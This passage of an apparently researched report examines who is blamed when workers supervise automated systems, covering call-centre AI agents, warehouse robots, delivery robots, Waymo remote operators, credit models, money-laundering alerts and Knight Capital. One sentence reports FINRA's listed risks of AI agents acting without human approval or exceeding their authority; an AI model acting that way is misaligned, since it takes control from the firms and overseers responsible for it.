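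A full transcript can also protect a worker who supervises an agent from blame. In the refund case at Taobao, it would show that the agent gave the wrong answer and the worker corrected it. Without the first three exchanges, a manager would see only a long chat with an unhappy customer. How well the transcript protects the worker depends largely on who can read it and whether the worker can use it too.

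### What unions have negotiated

Some union agreements limit what managers can do with recordings. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) describes several from American telecoms companies. One allows managers to use only eight monitored calls a month for discipline, and requires them to give feedback soon afterwards. Another requires the employer to notify workers of monitoring the same day. The same agreement allows discipline based on monitoring only for serious matters, such as fraud or gross abuse of a customer, or when coaching has not helped. O'Brady also mentions an agreement that bans keyword searches of calls, and cases in Germany and Italy where employers can monitor teams but not individuals.

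These limits suit the problem of transcripts well, because a cap on the number of calls works no matter how many the software records. They are less suited to a supervisor who is held responsible for an agent. Team-level monitoring would protect the supervisor from being singled out, but it could hide that one team gets all the angry customers.

Limits on monitoring may also be good for workers' health. O'Brady and Doellgast surveyed 1,894 unionised call centre workers in 2017. Those who found their performance targets reasonable were less emotionally exhausted, as were those who said monitoring helped them develop their skills. Workers who thought their union was effective were also less exhausted, partly because they saw monitoring as fairer and more useful. But only 5.4% of the workforce responded. Workers were also surveyed only once, so exhaustion may have led them to judge their targets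 and union more harshly.

*Worker Voice and Mutual Gains From Remote Performance Management* (O'Brady, Doellgast and Starcevic, 2025) later compared telecoms call centres in Canada, the United States and Germany. It found that strong worker representation restrained both monitoring and discipline, especially where institutions such as labour law supported it. Even a good agreement needs enforcing, and one American union official complained to O'Brady and Doellgast that managers exploited words such as "could" and "may".

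Collective agreements on AI are still uncommon. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* describes a 2024 survey in which only 20% of 148 European service unions had one. In March 2025, the outsourcing company Konecta Italia signed Italy's first company-level agreement on AI with a communications union. Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* finds that the union won real safeguards against surveillance but had more difficulty protecting workers from job losses and later uses of their data.

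Working from home can weaken such protections. O'Brady says that workers file fewer formal complaints when they fear losing permission to work remotely, and that they no longer see their union representatives in person. Taobao's supervisors also worked remotely, and as freelancers they may have had no collective agreement.

### Who bears a poor rating

A customer annoyed by the agent may give the chat one star even if a worker takes over and solves the problem. A tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, but it decided only what the airline owed the passenger, not whose score inside the company should suffer for a bad rating.

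At Taobao, customers gave one rating for the whole chat, with no separate scores for the agent and the worker. The pay rules suggest that the worker lost no money. Wang and colleagues do not say whether managers used these ratings for other purposes, such as deciding who got more shifts.

Older scoring rules in other call centres are harsher. A union representative at one American company told O'Brady and Doellgast that customers who were happy with the worker but angry at the company's policies would give the call the lowest score. Managers then listened to the worker's calls for reasons to discipline the worker. If a customer called again within 30 days, even about something else, the same company counted it against the last worker who had dealt with them. At another company, workers lost marks for transferring calls they couldn't resolve, such as when a technician passed on a customer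 who wanted to pay a bill.

Rules like these would blame workers for an AI agent's failures if they were applied to chats that the agent started. At Taobao, customers who had set off a frustration alert were 6 percentage points more likely to contact support again than similar customers whom a human had served throughout. The American company's rule would count all of those extra contacts against the worker who took over. The worker might have prevented some of them by trying harder, but could not have prevented the frustration that came before the alert.

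Specialists would be worst affected. If they took over the same mix of chats as the Taobao workers and did no better, their ratings would be about 0.23 points lower than those of colleagues who handled similar chats from the start. If the agent's unassisted chats also counted, the gap would be about 0.45 points. An employer that ranked everyone on one list would penalise people for taking the harder job, and good workers would have a reason to avoid it.

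Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that AI scores for the emotion in a call can change variable pay by up to 40%. At the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Greece, workers told Dencik and colleagues that bonuses depended on performance statistics and two evaluations a week. Neither study shows what happens to a worker's score when the caller was already angry with a chatbot. An employer could allow for that anger by measuring the caller's mood when the worker takes over, as Wang and colleagues did for their research, and judging the worker only on what happens next.

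The number of employers that make such an allowance is unknown. To find out, researchers would need pay and disciplinary records that show which chats an AI agent had started. They could then check whether workers who took over more of the chats it failed to handle earned less or received more warnings than colleagues who did equally good work.

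## Warehouses, delivery robots and remotely assisted vehicles

Many people in logistics work with automated machines without supervising them. A warehouse worker may work beside a robot, or collect goods in an order chosen by software, with little power to change what either does. People who follow delivery robots along the street or guide driverless cars remotely do supervise machines. Researchers have studied how good the warehouse jobs are, but not who gets blamed for errors. The best evidence on blame comes from driverless car companies and their regulators. A regulator may hold a company responsible for a remote worker's mistake, and the company can still discipline the worker.

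### Working beside a robot

Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 warehouses of one American online retailer. They do the same work, but some warehouses use robots to help collect customers' orders, some use conveyor belts, and in others workers pull carts by hand. One kind of robot carries goods around the building and meets or follows a worker. Another brings shelves to a worker who stays at a small workstation. Workers can start and stop both kinds, but they don't choose the route and have to wait for the robot before beginning the next task.

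Workers in the robot warehouses reported less control over their tasks and less use of their skills than workers in the cart warehouses. They felt less supported by managers and colleagues and less secure in their jobs. They were also less satisfied, more alienated and more inclined to quit. Physical demands were similar, probably because people still lift the items even though robots haul them. Conveyor warehouses scored about the same as robot warehouses, so the robots' effects seem typical of industrial automation rather than uniquely bad.

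Workers need less skill partly because they no longer have to know where anything is. An employee who wrote the retailer's training materials told Kowalski that people could start working with robots after an hour of instruction, while learning the other methods took several weeks. Workers at the fixed workstations reported less support and more physical strain than those whose robots moved around with them.

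The retailer did not assign robots to warehouses at random. Kowalski found little sign that it had chosen warehouses where jobs were already worse, but with only 16 warehouses, a few unusually good or bad managers could affect the comparison. Robots of this kind can report workers' mistakes, which may lead to counselling for poor performance. The survey measured job quality and did not cover blame, so it does not show whether managers blame workers for errors that the robots caused.

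### Following an algorithm's instructions

Far more warehouse workers take instructions from software than work with robots. Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues (2025) studied nine companies in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom for *Humans in Digitalised Logistics*. They interviewed 152 people inside the companies, 81 of them warehouse workers, and another 85 at organisations such as unions and technology suppliers. Only three of the warehouses used robots, but all of them used a management system that tracks stock, divides the work into small tasks and sends each worker the next one through a scanner, screen or headset.

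These systems left workers few decisions to make. One consultant said that a new worker could start after a tour and an hour of training on the device, and be reasonably efficient within a week. At workstations where machines deliver the goods, the machines also set the pace. One worker at such a station said, "You stop thinking after a while." Another, in Britain, walked 1,000 to 2,000 steps a day, down from 20,000, but standing still and repeating the same movements can also cause injuries. Some people liked having clear tasks and little responsibility, especially students who did not plan to stay.

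The scanners also record what workers do. A British worker said that if someone scanned nothing for 15 or 20 minutes, managers would ask what that person had been doing. Zanoni and colleagues described stress from this monitoring but did not measure how managers divide blame between a worker and the software. A Belgian worker complained that the system planned routes for speed and ignored weight, so people lifted heavier loads. A worker who took a slower route to avoid a heavy lift might have a good reason that the record did not show.

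In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Jiankun Sun, Dennis Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when workers depart from an algorithm's instructions. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm told workers which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they knew something the algorithm did not and had a better solution, and sometimes because the prescribed packing was so complicated that they could not or would not follow it exactly. On average, the departures made packing slower.

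The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted when a worker would switch to a larger box and adjusted the instructions in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. Among the packages the new version targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

Workers' departures from the algorithm's instructions added time overall, so the result does not simply favor giving workers more freedom. But their choices reflected information that the algorithm did not have, and the researchers could use it only because the workers had been free to choose. The experiment measured box choices and packing time, not blame. A manager who counted every departure as an error would treat a worker who had found a better box the same as one who could not get the lid shut.

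### The people behind delivery robots

Supervisors of delivery robots can be hard to spot. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks walking alongside robots that carry food and other orders in two districts of Seoul. They also interviewed field operators and people at 15 shops and restaurants. The robots seemed to travel by themselves, but operators in casual clothes and face masks followed them with phones and controllers. The operators changed the robots' routes or speed and handled faults. Each morning, they drove the robots by hand to their waiting places. When a customer came to collect an order, the operators hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer struggled.

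Operators probably did not always follow the robots. A building's facility manager told the researchers that seeing a young man behind a robot meant it was a test day. When operators were there, they had much more control than most people who supervise software, because they could see the street and take over the robot. They had less influence over its design. One operator said, "Developers aren't here—just us."

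Hiding the operators could affect who gets blamed, although Cheon and Shin did not measure blame. A customer who never sees an operator is unlikely to blame one, but the operator's employer knows who was on duty.

Shop staff took on part of the work too. Motorcycle couriers used to come in and pick up the food, but now staff had to carry it outside and load it into the robot. If an order was too big, they split it between several robots. They also had to watch a separate app, which kept beeping if they did not open the robot's lid in time, and then somebody would call them. One worker who was alone at the counter could not keep up. A salad shop owner said taking part cost nothing and was good publicity, but that leaves out the time staff spent on these tasks.

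The delivery platforms evaluated shops on how quickly they responded and how often deliveries were late. Staff who prepared an order on time could still do little about a robot that had stopped behind a parked bicycle. Some shops protected themselves by refusing robot orders at busy times, which gave them some control over their workload. The study describes the extra work and pressure in detail but does not report whether anyone was penalised for a robot's delay.

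### How remote assistance works

A driverless car may have no person nearby to help it. Companies instead employ remote operators, who answer its questions from an office. In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, a typical request goes like this:

1. The car meets a situation it is unsure about and sends a request for help. It may do this even if it could safely continue alone.
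2. Software passes the request to a free operator who is certified to handle that type of question.
3. The operator looks at the car's surroundings and reviews what it is asking.
4. The operator answers the question or suggests a path.
5. The car's software decides whether to use the advice, and the operator returns to the pool to wait for another request.

According to Waymo's reply to the senator, an exchange between a car and an operator takes seconds on average, and the car resolves most of its requests before an operator answers. What operators can see depends on the company. Zoox's operators can see and hear what the car detects and see its planned actions. Motional's operators receive data from the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see the cabin.

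Waymo's operators respond only when a car flags a problem and do not watch particular cars for trouble. They therefore cannot correct an error that the car does not detect, and they join each situation partway through.

Most of the companies insist that their operators only advise. Aurora's driverless trucks, for example, act on an operator's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Tesla's operators, however, can also drive the car as a last resort. The table compares four of the companies' replies.

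| Company | What operators can do | Typical working time | What happens after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | 12-hour shifts | The company investigates and may change its tools or procedures |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one the car proposes | Shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | A simulation for training and individual counselling, then dismissal if serious problems continue |
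| Tesla | Give advice, change the route, nudge the car or, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | 7.5 hours of active work | Coaching away from live work if an audit finds a gap in the operator's knowledge |
| Waymo | Give advice, or in rare cases prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | Nine-hour shifts | Immediate loss of certification, then retraining |

As of its February 2026 reply, Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Whether an operator advises or drives matters for responsibility, because an operator who steers a car has more direct control than one whose suggestion the car can reject. But advice can still determine what the car does. If an operator answers the car's query about whether the road ahead is closed, and the car acts on that answer, the operator has made the important decision without steering.

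Waymo measures whether its operators answer correctly and how long they take. Motional tracks whether its operators complete requests successfully and how quickly. Accuracy and speed can conflict, since an operator who looks twice at a confusing picture takes longer. The replies describe rules for discipline, but not how often the companies use them or whether operators who lost their certification could have avoided the mistake.

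### How many vehicles each operator covers

Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That averages roughly 43 vehicles per operator, though no operator watches that many at once. Waymo keeps its actual operator-to-vehicle ratio confidential.

An operator's workload depends on how many requests the cars make and how long each one takes. Waymo's fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 operators on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for every 34 rides. If each ride produced one request that took 30 seconds, operators would be busy for 17 minutes of every hour. With three requests per ride, they would be busy for 51 minutes and have little rest between requests.

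*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators step in. Without that information, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a low number of operators means that the cars seldom need help or that the operators are rushing.

An operator who has plenty of time on average may have very little if many cars need help at once. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put out traffic lights and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. Companies can prepare for a sudden rise in requests by planning to bring in more operators or take cars out of service, which an operator who is falling behind cannot do. Zoox says that it tracks how busy its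 operators are and can take either step.

A regulator could instead set a fixed limit on the number of vehicles per operator. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress (2026). Such a limit is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how often the vehicles need help, so an operator could have more work with three unreliable cars than with 40 reliable ones.

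The number of robots one person can safely supervise is also likely to differ between jobs and between people. Some operators of delivery and rescue robots watch live video for long periods instead of waiting for requests. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked people's eyes as they watched two robots, each filmed by three cameras, and asked them why they looked from one view to another. The patterns varied from person to person. The study does not show how many robots each person could safely supervise or who would be blamed for missing something.

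### Wrong advice about a school bus

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how hard it can be to judge an operator. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as the law requires, and sent a remote operator in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally, and nobody crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Its findings were preliminary, and it had not determined the cause.

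The operator could presumably have prevented the violation by answering "Yes", which would have kept the car where it was. It is less clear whether they had the information to do so, because the NTSB does not describe what the operator's screen showed or how long they looked at it. If the lights and stop arms were plainly visible, most trained operators would have answered correctly, and this one deserves some of the blame. But a careful colleague might have made the same mistake if another vehicle or a poor picture hid them. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the operator outdated information. That is possible, but Waymo's typical delay from its American centres is only about 150 milliseconds, which would hardly matter when a bus is standing still.

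All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. The safeguard should work better for suggested paths than for answers about road conditions. If an operator suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But if the car requests help determining whether a bus has its signals on, it needs the answer to judge whether moving is safe. Waymo's engineers would have to decide whether to design the car to stay put when its camera data conflicts with the operator's answer.

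The operator's answer also cannot explain why Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported several cases since the start of the school year. The federal road safety regulator began looking into them in October 2025, and Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles that December. A trade magazine still headlined its story *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) before the board had determined the cause. Elish described similar early press coverage of accidents.

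Officials have not shielded the company as one would expect from Elish's argument. The NTSB made Waymo a party to its investigation and was also looking into the similar incidents. In California, police have been able since 1 July 2026 to issue a notice to the manufacturer, rather than to a remote operator, when a driverless vehicle appears to break a traffic law, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

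California can also limit a manufacturer's fleet size, locations or speeds when public safety requires it. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists these powers along with new training, licensing and permit standards for remote staff. The limits affect the manufacturer, which can improve the software, hire more operators or give them a better view. But they do not apply in Texas, and a traffic notice does not decide who would have to pay if wrong advice led to an injury.

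Remote operators should bear less blame when a car hits someone without having requested assistance. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, an operator in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo says that remote assistance is not designed to prevent collisions in real time. Its operators' role therefore differs from that of the safety driver in the Uber test-vehicle crash, who sat in the car and was supposed to watch the road.

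Operators can still face consequences from their employer that no regulator imposes. Waymo says in its letter that it uses "instant decertification for mistakes" and requires retraining before a return to live work. Taking someone off live requests may be a sensible precaution while the company finds out what went wrong. It would be a fair punishment only if the operator could have seen the right answer, which Waymo may be able to check from its recordings.

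## Lending, fraud checks and trading

The time available to respond to an automated system varies much more in finance than at Waymo, where a remote operator has seconds to answer a car's request for help. A loan officer may talk to a borrower for half an hour before overruling a credit model, but a faulty trading system can send more than a thousand orders in one second. Loan officers can improve on a model's recommendations if they override the right ones. Analysts who review alerts about suspicious payments rarely learn whether they were right, and people who watch trading systems often cannot stop one before it loses a lot of money. Regulators also expect financial firms to decide in advance which senior people will be held responsible if something goes wrong.

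Most of the systems in these studies are older than AI agents. A credit model only makes recommendations, and the trading software in the best-known case was ordinary code with a bug. But the people who oversee these systems may also have to answer for errors they could not have prevented.

| Job | What the worker can change | Time available | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Whether to lend and how much, and sometimes the interest rate and term | Half an hour or more | The model's recommendation, sometimes its reasons, and what the borrower says |
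| Alert analyst | Whether to close an alert or investigate it further | Probably less than an hour | Account records, but only for activity that the software flagged |
| Trader or risk officer | Whether to stop the system, and perhaps its limits beforehand | Seconds or minutes | Live positions and warnings, but often not the cause of the problem |

### Overriding a credit model

Companies often lend to business customers by delivering goods and letting them pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, tested whether such lenders do better with more freedom to depart from a model's advice. According to the 2019 working paper, *Machine + Man*, all 428 lenders used a platform that recommended a credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, the platform gave about half of them, chosen at random, a slider to adjust the limit, with instructions to use their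 expertise and any private information about the customer.

Lenders who had the slider departed further from the model's recommendations. They lent about the same total amount but divided it differently among their customers. Over the next two months, their customers' late payments fell by 13% more than those of the other lenders' customers. The benefit came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had less data. The extra discretion made no clear difference for public companies or for private companies with social media accounts.

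The slider led to more late payments among customers that several suppliers were competing for. But total orders also grew faster for lenders with the slider, so some may have knowingly taken a risk to win business. A manager who counted only late payments would treat that decision as a mistake.

Before the experiment, some of these lenders may have known more than the model but lacked the authority to act on it. Their employers restricted how far they could depart from the model's recommendation, and some needed approval from senior management. Most used the platform's report to document loan approvals. The slider changed the figure in the report, so a lender could override the model and still have the document needed for approval. The platform did not save these adjustments, so if a customer later failed to pay, a manager might not be able to tell from the platform whether the model or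 the lender had chosen the limit.

Costello and colleagues had only two months of results and did not preregister the study. They also had to infer from the amounts lent how people had used the slider. Costello served on the platform's advisory board.

A newer experiment suggests that overriding an algorithm helps only in moderation. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had people and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together, with more or less information about the borrower and with or without the algorithm's reasons. Together they made better decisions than either did alone, but too much disagreement made decisions worse. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which people corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

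People did best when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons did not fit together. Showing them the reasons did not make them disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it helped them choose better cases to disagree about. They wrongly rejected fewer borrowers without approving significantly more who would default. Lu and Zhang likewise found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. The two papers share authors and have similar designs, so they may not be independent evidence.

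*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment in car lending, found that loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those approved by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky or complicated ones. The experiment compared the algorithm with human underwriters, so an employer wondering whether it still needs loan officers cannot learn from it what a person could add by checking the algorithm's work.

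### Making loan officers answer for defaults

A Chinese company that lends to small businesses tried holding its loan officers responsible for the quality of their decisions. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of the company's officers approved in 2024. An AI model first recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The officer then met the borrower online for about 30 minutes, made the final decision and recorded the reasons. In 61% of the approved loans, the officer had overridden the AI's recommendation to refuse.

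These officers had far more control than a worker watching three chats. They could question the borrower, take time to think and change every term of the loan. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned slightly more on average than the AI's would have, mainly because the officers lent more, but earned less on 43% of loans. Officers added less value when the borrower came from their home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours of the day. The company encouraged officers to compete by displaying everyone's progress on a large screen.

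Until July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating the officers, who tended to focus on how many loans they approved. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans and the default rate over the previous 12 months. After the change, home-town ties did less damage and officers made better use of what they learned about a borrower's family and business prospects, but tiredness and pressure from colleagues did more damage. Accountability may have reduced favouritism, which officers could control, without helping them stay alert when they were busy.

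Officers who asked for documents that the AI had already processed also did worse, and this pattern became stronger after the change. Chen and colleagues interpret these requests as distrust of the AI. Officers who expected to answer for defaults may instead have wanted papers on file to defend themselves. If so, this would be a real workplace example of people preparing their defence when they should be thinking about the decision.

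The study was not an experiment, and the company separated its lending department from its sales department around the same time, which could explain some of the changes. The AI's profits are also estimates, because nobody made the loans on its terms.

Default rates are a fairer measure here than customer ratings were in the call centres, because the company assigned applications at random and no officer systematically got the worst borrowers. Luck still affects each officer's default rate, though. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024. If each loan had a 3% chance of default, an officer would expect about 24 defaults but could easily have 19 or 29 without being any more or less careful.

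A human's final say can also affect how customers respond to advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a large European savings bank that compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a banker had the final say. Customers followed the advice more often when a banker was involved, and its quality was no lower. They may also be more likely to blame the banker if they lose money, though the experiment did not test this.

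### Clearing suspicious activity alerts

Banks use software to look for signs of money laundering, such as a series of cash deposits just below a reporting limit. The software raises an alert, and an analyst either closes it or opens a case. Some cases end in a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. A fraud analyst can sometimes hold a payment before the money leaves, but a money-laundering analyst usually reviews one that has already gone through.

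Most alerts lead to no further action. Banks surveyed for *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking trade group, reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. The other 24 were not necessarily false alarms, since one report can cover several alerts and an analyst can close an alert by mistake. Among banks that kept track, the police and other agencies followed up on a median of 4% of reports. At that rate, about one alert in 600 would lead to a follow-up.

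The published figures allow only a rough estimate of how long an analyst spends on each alert. The survey's participants employed over 14,000 people on money-laundering and sanctions compliance. If each person worked 1,800 hours a year and only reviewed alerts, they would have had about 95 minutes per alert. The actual time must have been shorter, because they also had other work, including 5.2 million reports on large cash transactions.

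Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* reports that a later survey by the same group, the Bank Policy Institute, found 21.41 staff hours per report filed, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. The institute (2024) divided the total hours of the staff involved by the number of reports, so its figure includes time spent on alerts that did not lead to a report. FinCEN's figure leaves out much of that work. The institute represents banks that want lighter reporting rules, so it has an interest in a high number.

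| Basis | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All compliance staff | 14,000 people × 1,800 hours ÷ 16 million alerts | 95 minutes per alert at most |
| Staff hours per report | 21.41 hours ÷ 25 alerts | 51 minutes per alert, including investigations and writing reports |
| FinCEN's assumption | 1.8 million hours ÷ 5.56 million cases | About 20 minutes per case |

FinCEN's assumption comes from Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020), and it covers only alerts that have already become cases. Analysts probably close most other alerts faster. The second calculation combines surveys from different years, and newer software may raise fewer pointless alerts.

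At 20 minutes each, an analyst could clear 24 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and about one of them would lead to a report. The prevalence effect makes people miss things in this kind of work. The analyst also gets little feedback. If they wrongly close an alert, they may never hear about it, or may hear years later when an investigator finds their name beside it.

An analyst cannot catch payments that the software never flagged. The bank chooses the software's settings and the number of analysts, so it controls how many payments they see and how long they can spend on each.

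Regulators may have made this worse by rewarding banks for activity. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a 2018 statement to the US Senate on behalf of the banking industry, Baer complained that bank examiners counted alerts, reports and compliance staff but did not know how often a bank had helped to catch criminals. A bank that made its software more sensitive would look more diligent by that measure, but its analysts would have less time for each alert unless it hired more of them.

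### Stopping a trading system

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock market. A defect stopped the software from recognising when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Courthouse News reported that Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

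Someone at Knight could presumably have switched the software off. But to do so in time, they would have had to notice the problem, identify the system causing it, decide that stopping was worth the disruption to customers, and find the right way to stop it. The software was sending an average of nearly 1,500 orders a second, so about 15,000 would have gone out in the ten seconds someone might take to read a warning. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes how orders kept going out while Knight's technology staff looked for the fault.

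People had a better chance to catch the problem before the market opened. That morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the software and identified an error, but nobody acted on them. According to Advisor.ca, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. We can't judge whether the recipients were careless without knowing how many similar emails they got on a normal day and whether anyone had told them what the messages meant.

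An automatic limit would have been much more reliable. Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but had not connected it to the order system to stop trading at a set threshold. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by almost $150 million a minute, so a $200 million limit would have stopped the software in less than a minute and a half. A risk officer can have real control over a system like this, but mostly by setting and testing limits beforehand.

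The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, penalised Knight after finding that it lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked (SEC, 2013). It was the first case under a 2010 rule on controlling access to markets. Investment Executive reports that Knight, without admitting or denying the findings, paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists among the missing controls a way to halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

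In this case, the SEC examined what Knight should have built before the nearest person had to react, and did not treat that person as the cause. This counts against the idea that blame always falls on the worker and shields the company, although the SEC's order does not show whether Knight disciplined anyone privately.

The case also complicates the earlier argument that employers underinvest in fixes because customers bear most of the harm. Knight itself bore the trading loss, which was almost 40 times the penalty. The company had a strong financial reason to install better controls but did not, perhaps because nobody senior had thought hard enough about a disaster that seemed unlikely.

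### Naming senior managers in advance

British regulators try to give senior managers a personal reason to think about such disasters. Under the Senior Managers Regime, financial firms divide responsibility for their main activities among named people, whom the regulators approve. A Statement of Responsibilities records what each person is accountable for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, Addleshaw Goddard explains, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A manager who took those steps has a defence.

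The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat their customers, does not plan special rules for AI, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised this approach as "wait-and-see" and asked the FCA to publish guidance on accountability by the end of the year.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the FCA's board, considers how the regime will work as AI systems act more independently. Its five human roles have the same names as those of Feng and colleagues. Mills thinks the regime works well when a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it or decides after hearing its recommendation. The regime is harder to apply when the person only approves what the AI has prepared. When the AI acts within limits and the person just monitors it, a firm may struggle to show that anyone had "meaningful human control". Mills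 thinks accountability is still clear in that case, but harder to exercise.

Everyone would know whom to blame for an error, but that person might have been unable to prevent it. Some in the industry say it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand. The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect them to understand it, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime never required senior managers to do every task themselves.

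Finn and colleagues have a good point. The head of a bank's lending business could not check every loan when people made all the decisions, either. A senior manager can, however, decide how much an agent may lend, how the bank tests it, and how many cases each worker reviews. It would be fair to hold the manager responsible for those decisions, but much less fair to punish them for a single odd refusal that no reasonable test would have revealed.

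American rules place more of the duty on the firm. Brokers must have a supervisory system and written procedures, and must name qualified managers to carry them out. The rule that Knight broke also requires a chief executive to certify the firm's controls every year. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees American brokers, gives new attention to AI agents. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* lists the risks that FINRA identifies, including agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or are hard to audit.

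FINRA is applying its existing rules to AI systems. DLA Piper (2025) concludes that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality testing when firms use generative AI for supervision. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA also describes logging prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and having people check regularly for errors and bias.

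### Protection or a second person to blame

Holding a senior manager accountable could protect front-line staff because the manager has the power to fix the cause of errors. The head of a department may be able to hire more staff and change the software's settings, which an analyst who reviews alerts cannot do. Mills also argues that personal accountability can stop firms from treating penalties as a routine cost. A manager who might lose their career over an agent's errors could pay for the fix that the employer in the earlier worked example refused to buy.

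Once an error is public, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. A statement written a year earlier also makes it harder for a senior manager to claim that staffing or testing was a junior colleague's job.

But the manager's defence may create new risks for the worker. A manager can show that they took reasonable steps by producing a procedure that required a human to check every decision, and records showing that a human did. If an analyst approved a bad payment after two minutes, those same records make the analyst look careless. That is unfair if the analyst could not have taken longer, and a regulator who asked only whether the procedure existed would not find this out.

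Naming one person as responsible does not clear anyone else either. Conduct rules in the wider British regime require most employees of financial firms to act with due skill, care and diligence. An employer can also discipline staff whatever the regulator decides. The Chinese lender included default rates in its loan officers' evaluations, and a British bank could do the same while naming a senior manager as responsible for lending.

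Lu argues in the ASU News interview that accountability should rest with the whole decision-making system, including the rules on when people may override the algorithm. That describes the causes of an error well, but someone still has to answer to regulators for how the system works and risk losing their job over it. A senior manager is a better choice for that role than an analyst who had no say in the system.

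None of this shows how front-line staff fare. Britain applied the regime to banks in 2016 and to most other financial firms in 2019. Researchers could therefore compare warnings and dismissals at the two groups between those years. If naming managers protects staff, discipline for errors that workers could not have prevented should have fallen at the banks first.

The argument for protection seems stronger in a regulator's investigation than inside the firm. Suppose an analyst who reviews 24 alerts a day closes one that turns out to involve a drug gang. The FCA could ask the senior manager why the analyst had only 20 minutes to look at it, and the manager would need a good answer. But the investigation might take years, and the bank could dismiss the analyst within a week.

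## What people who supervise agents report

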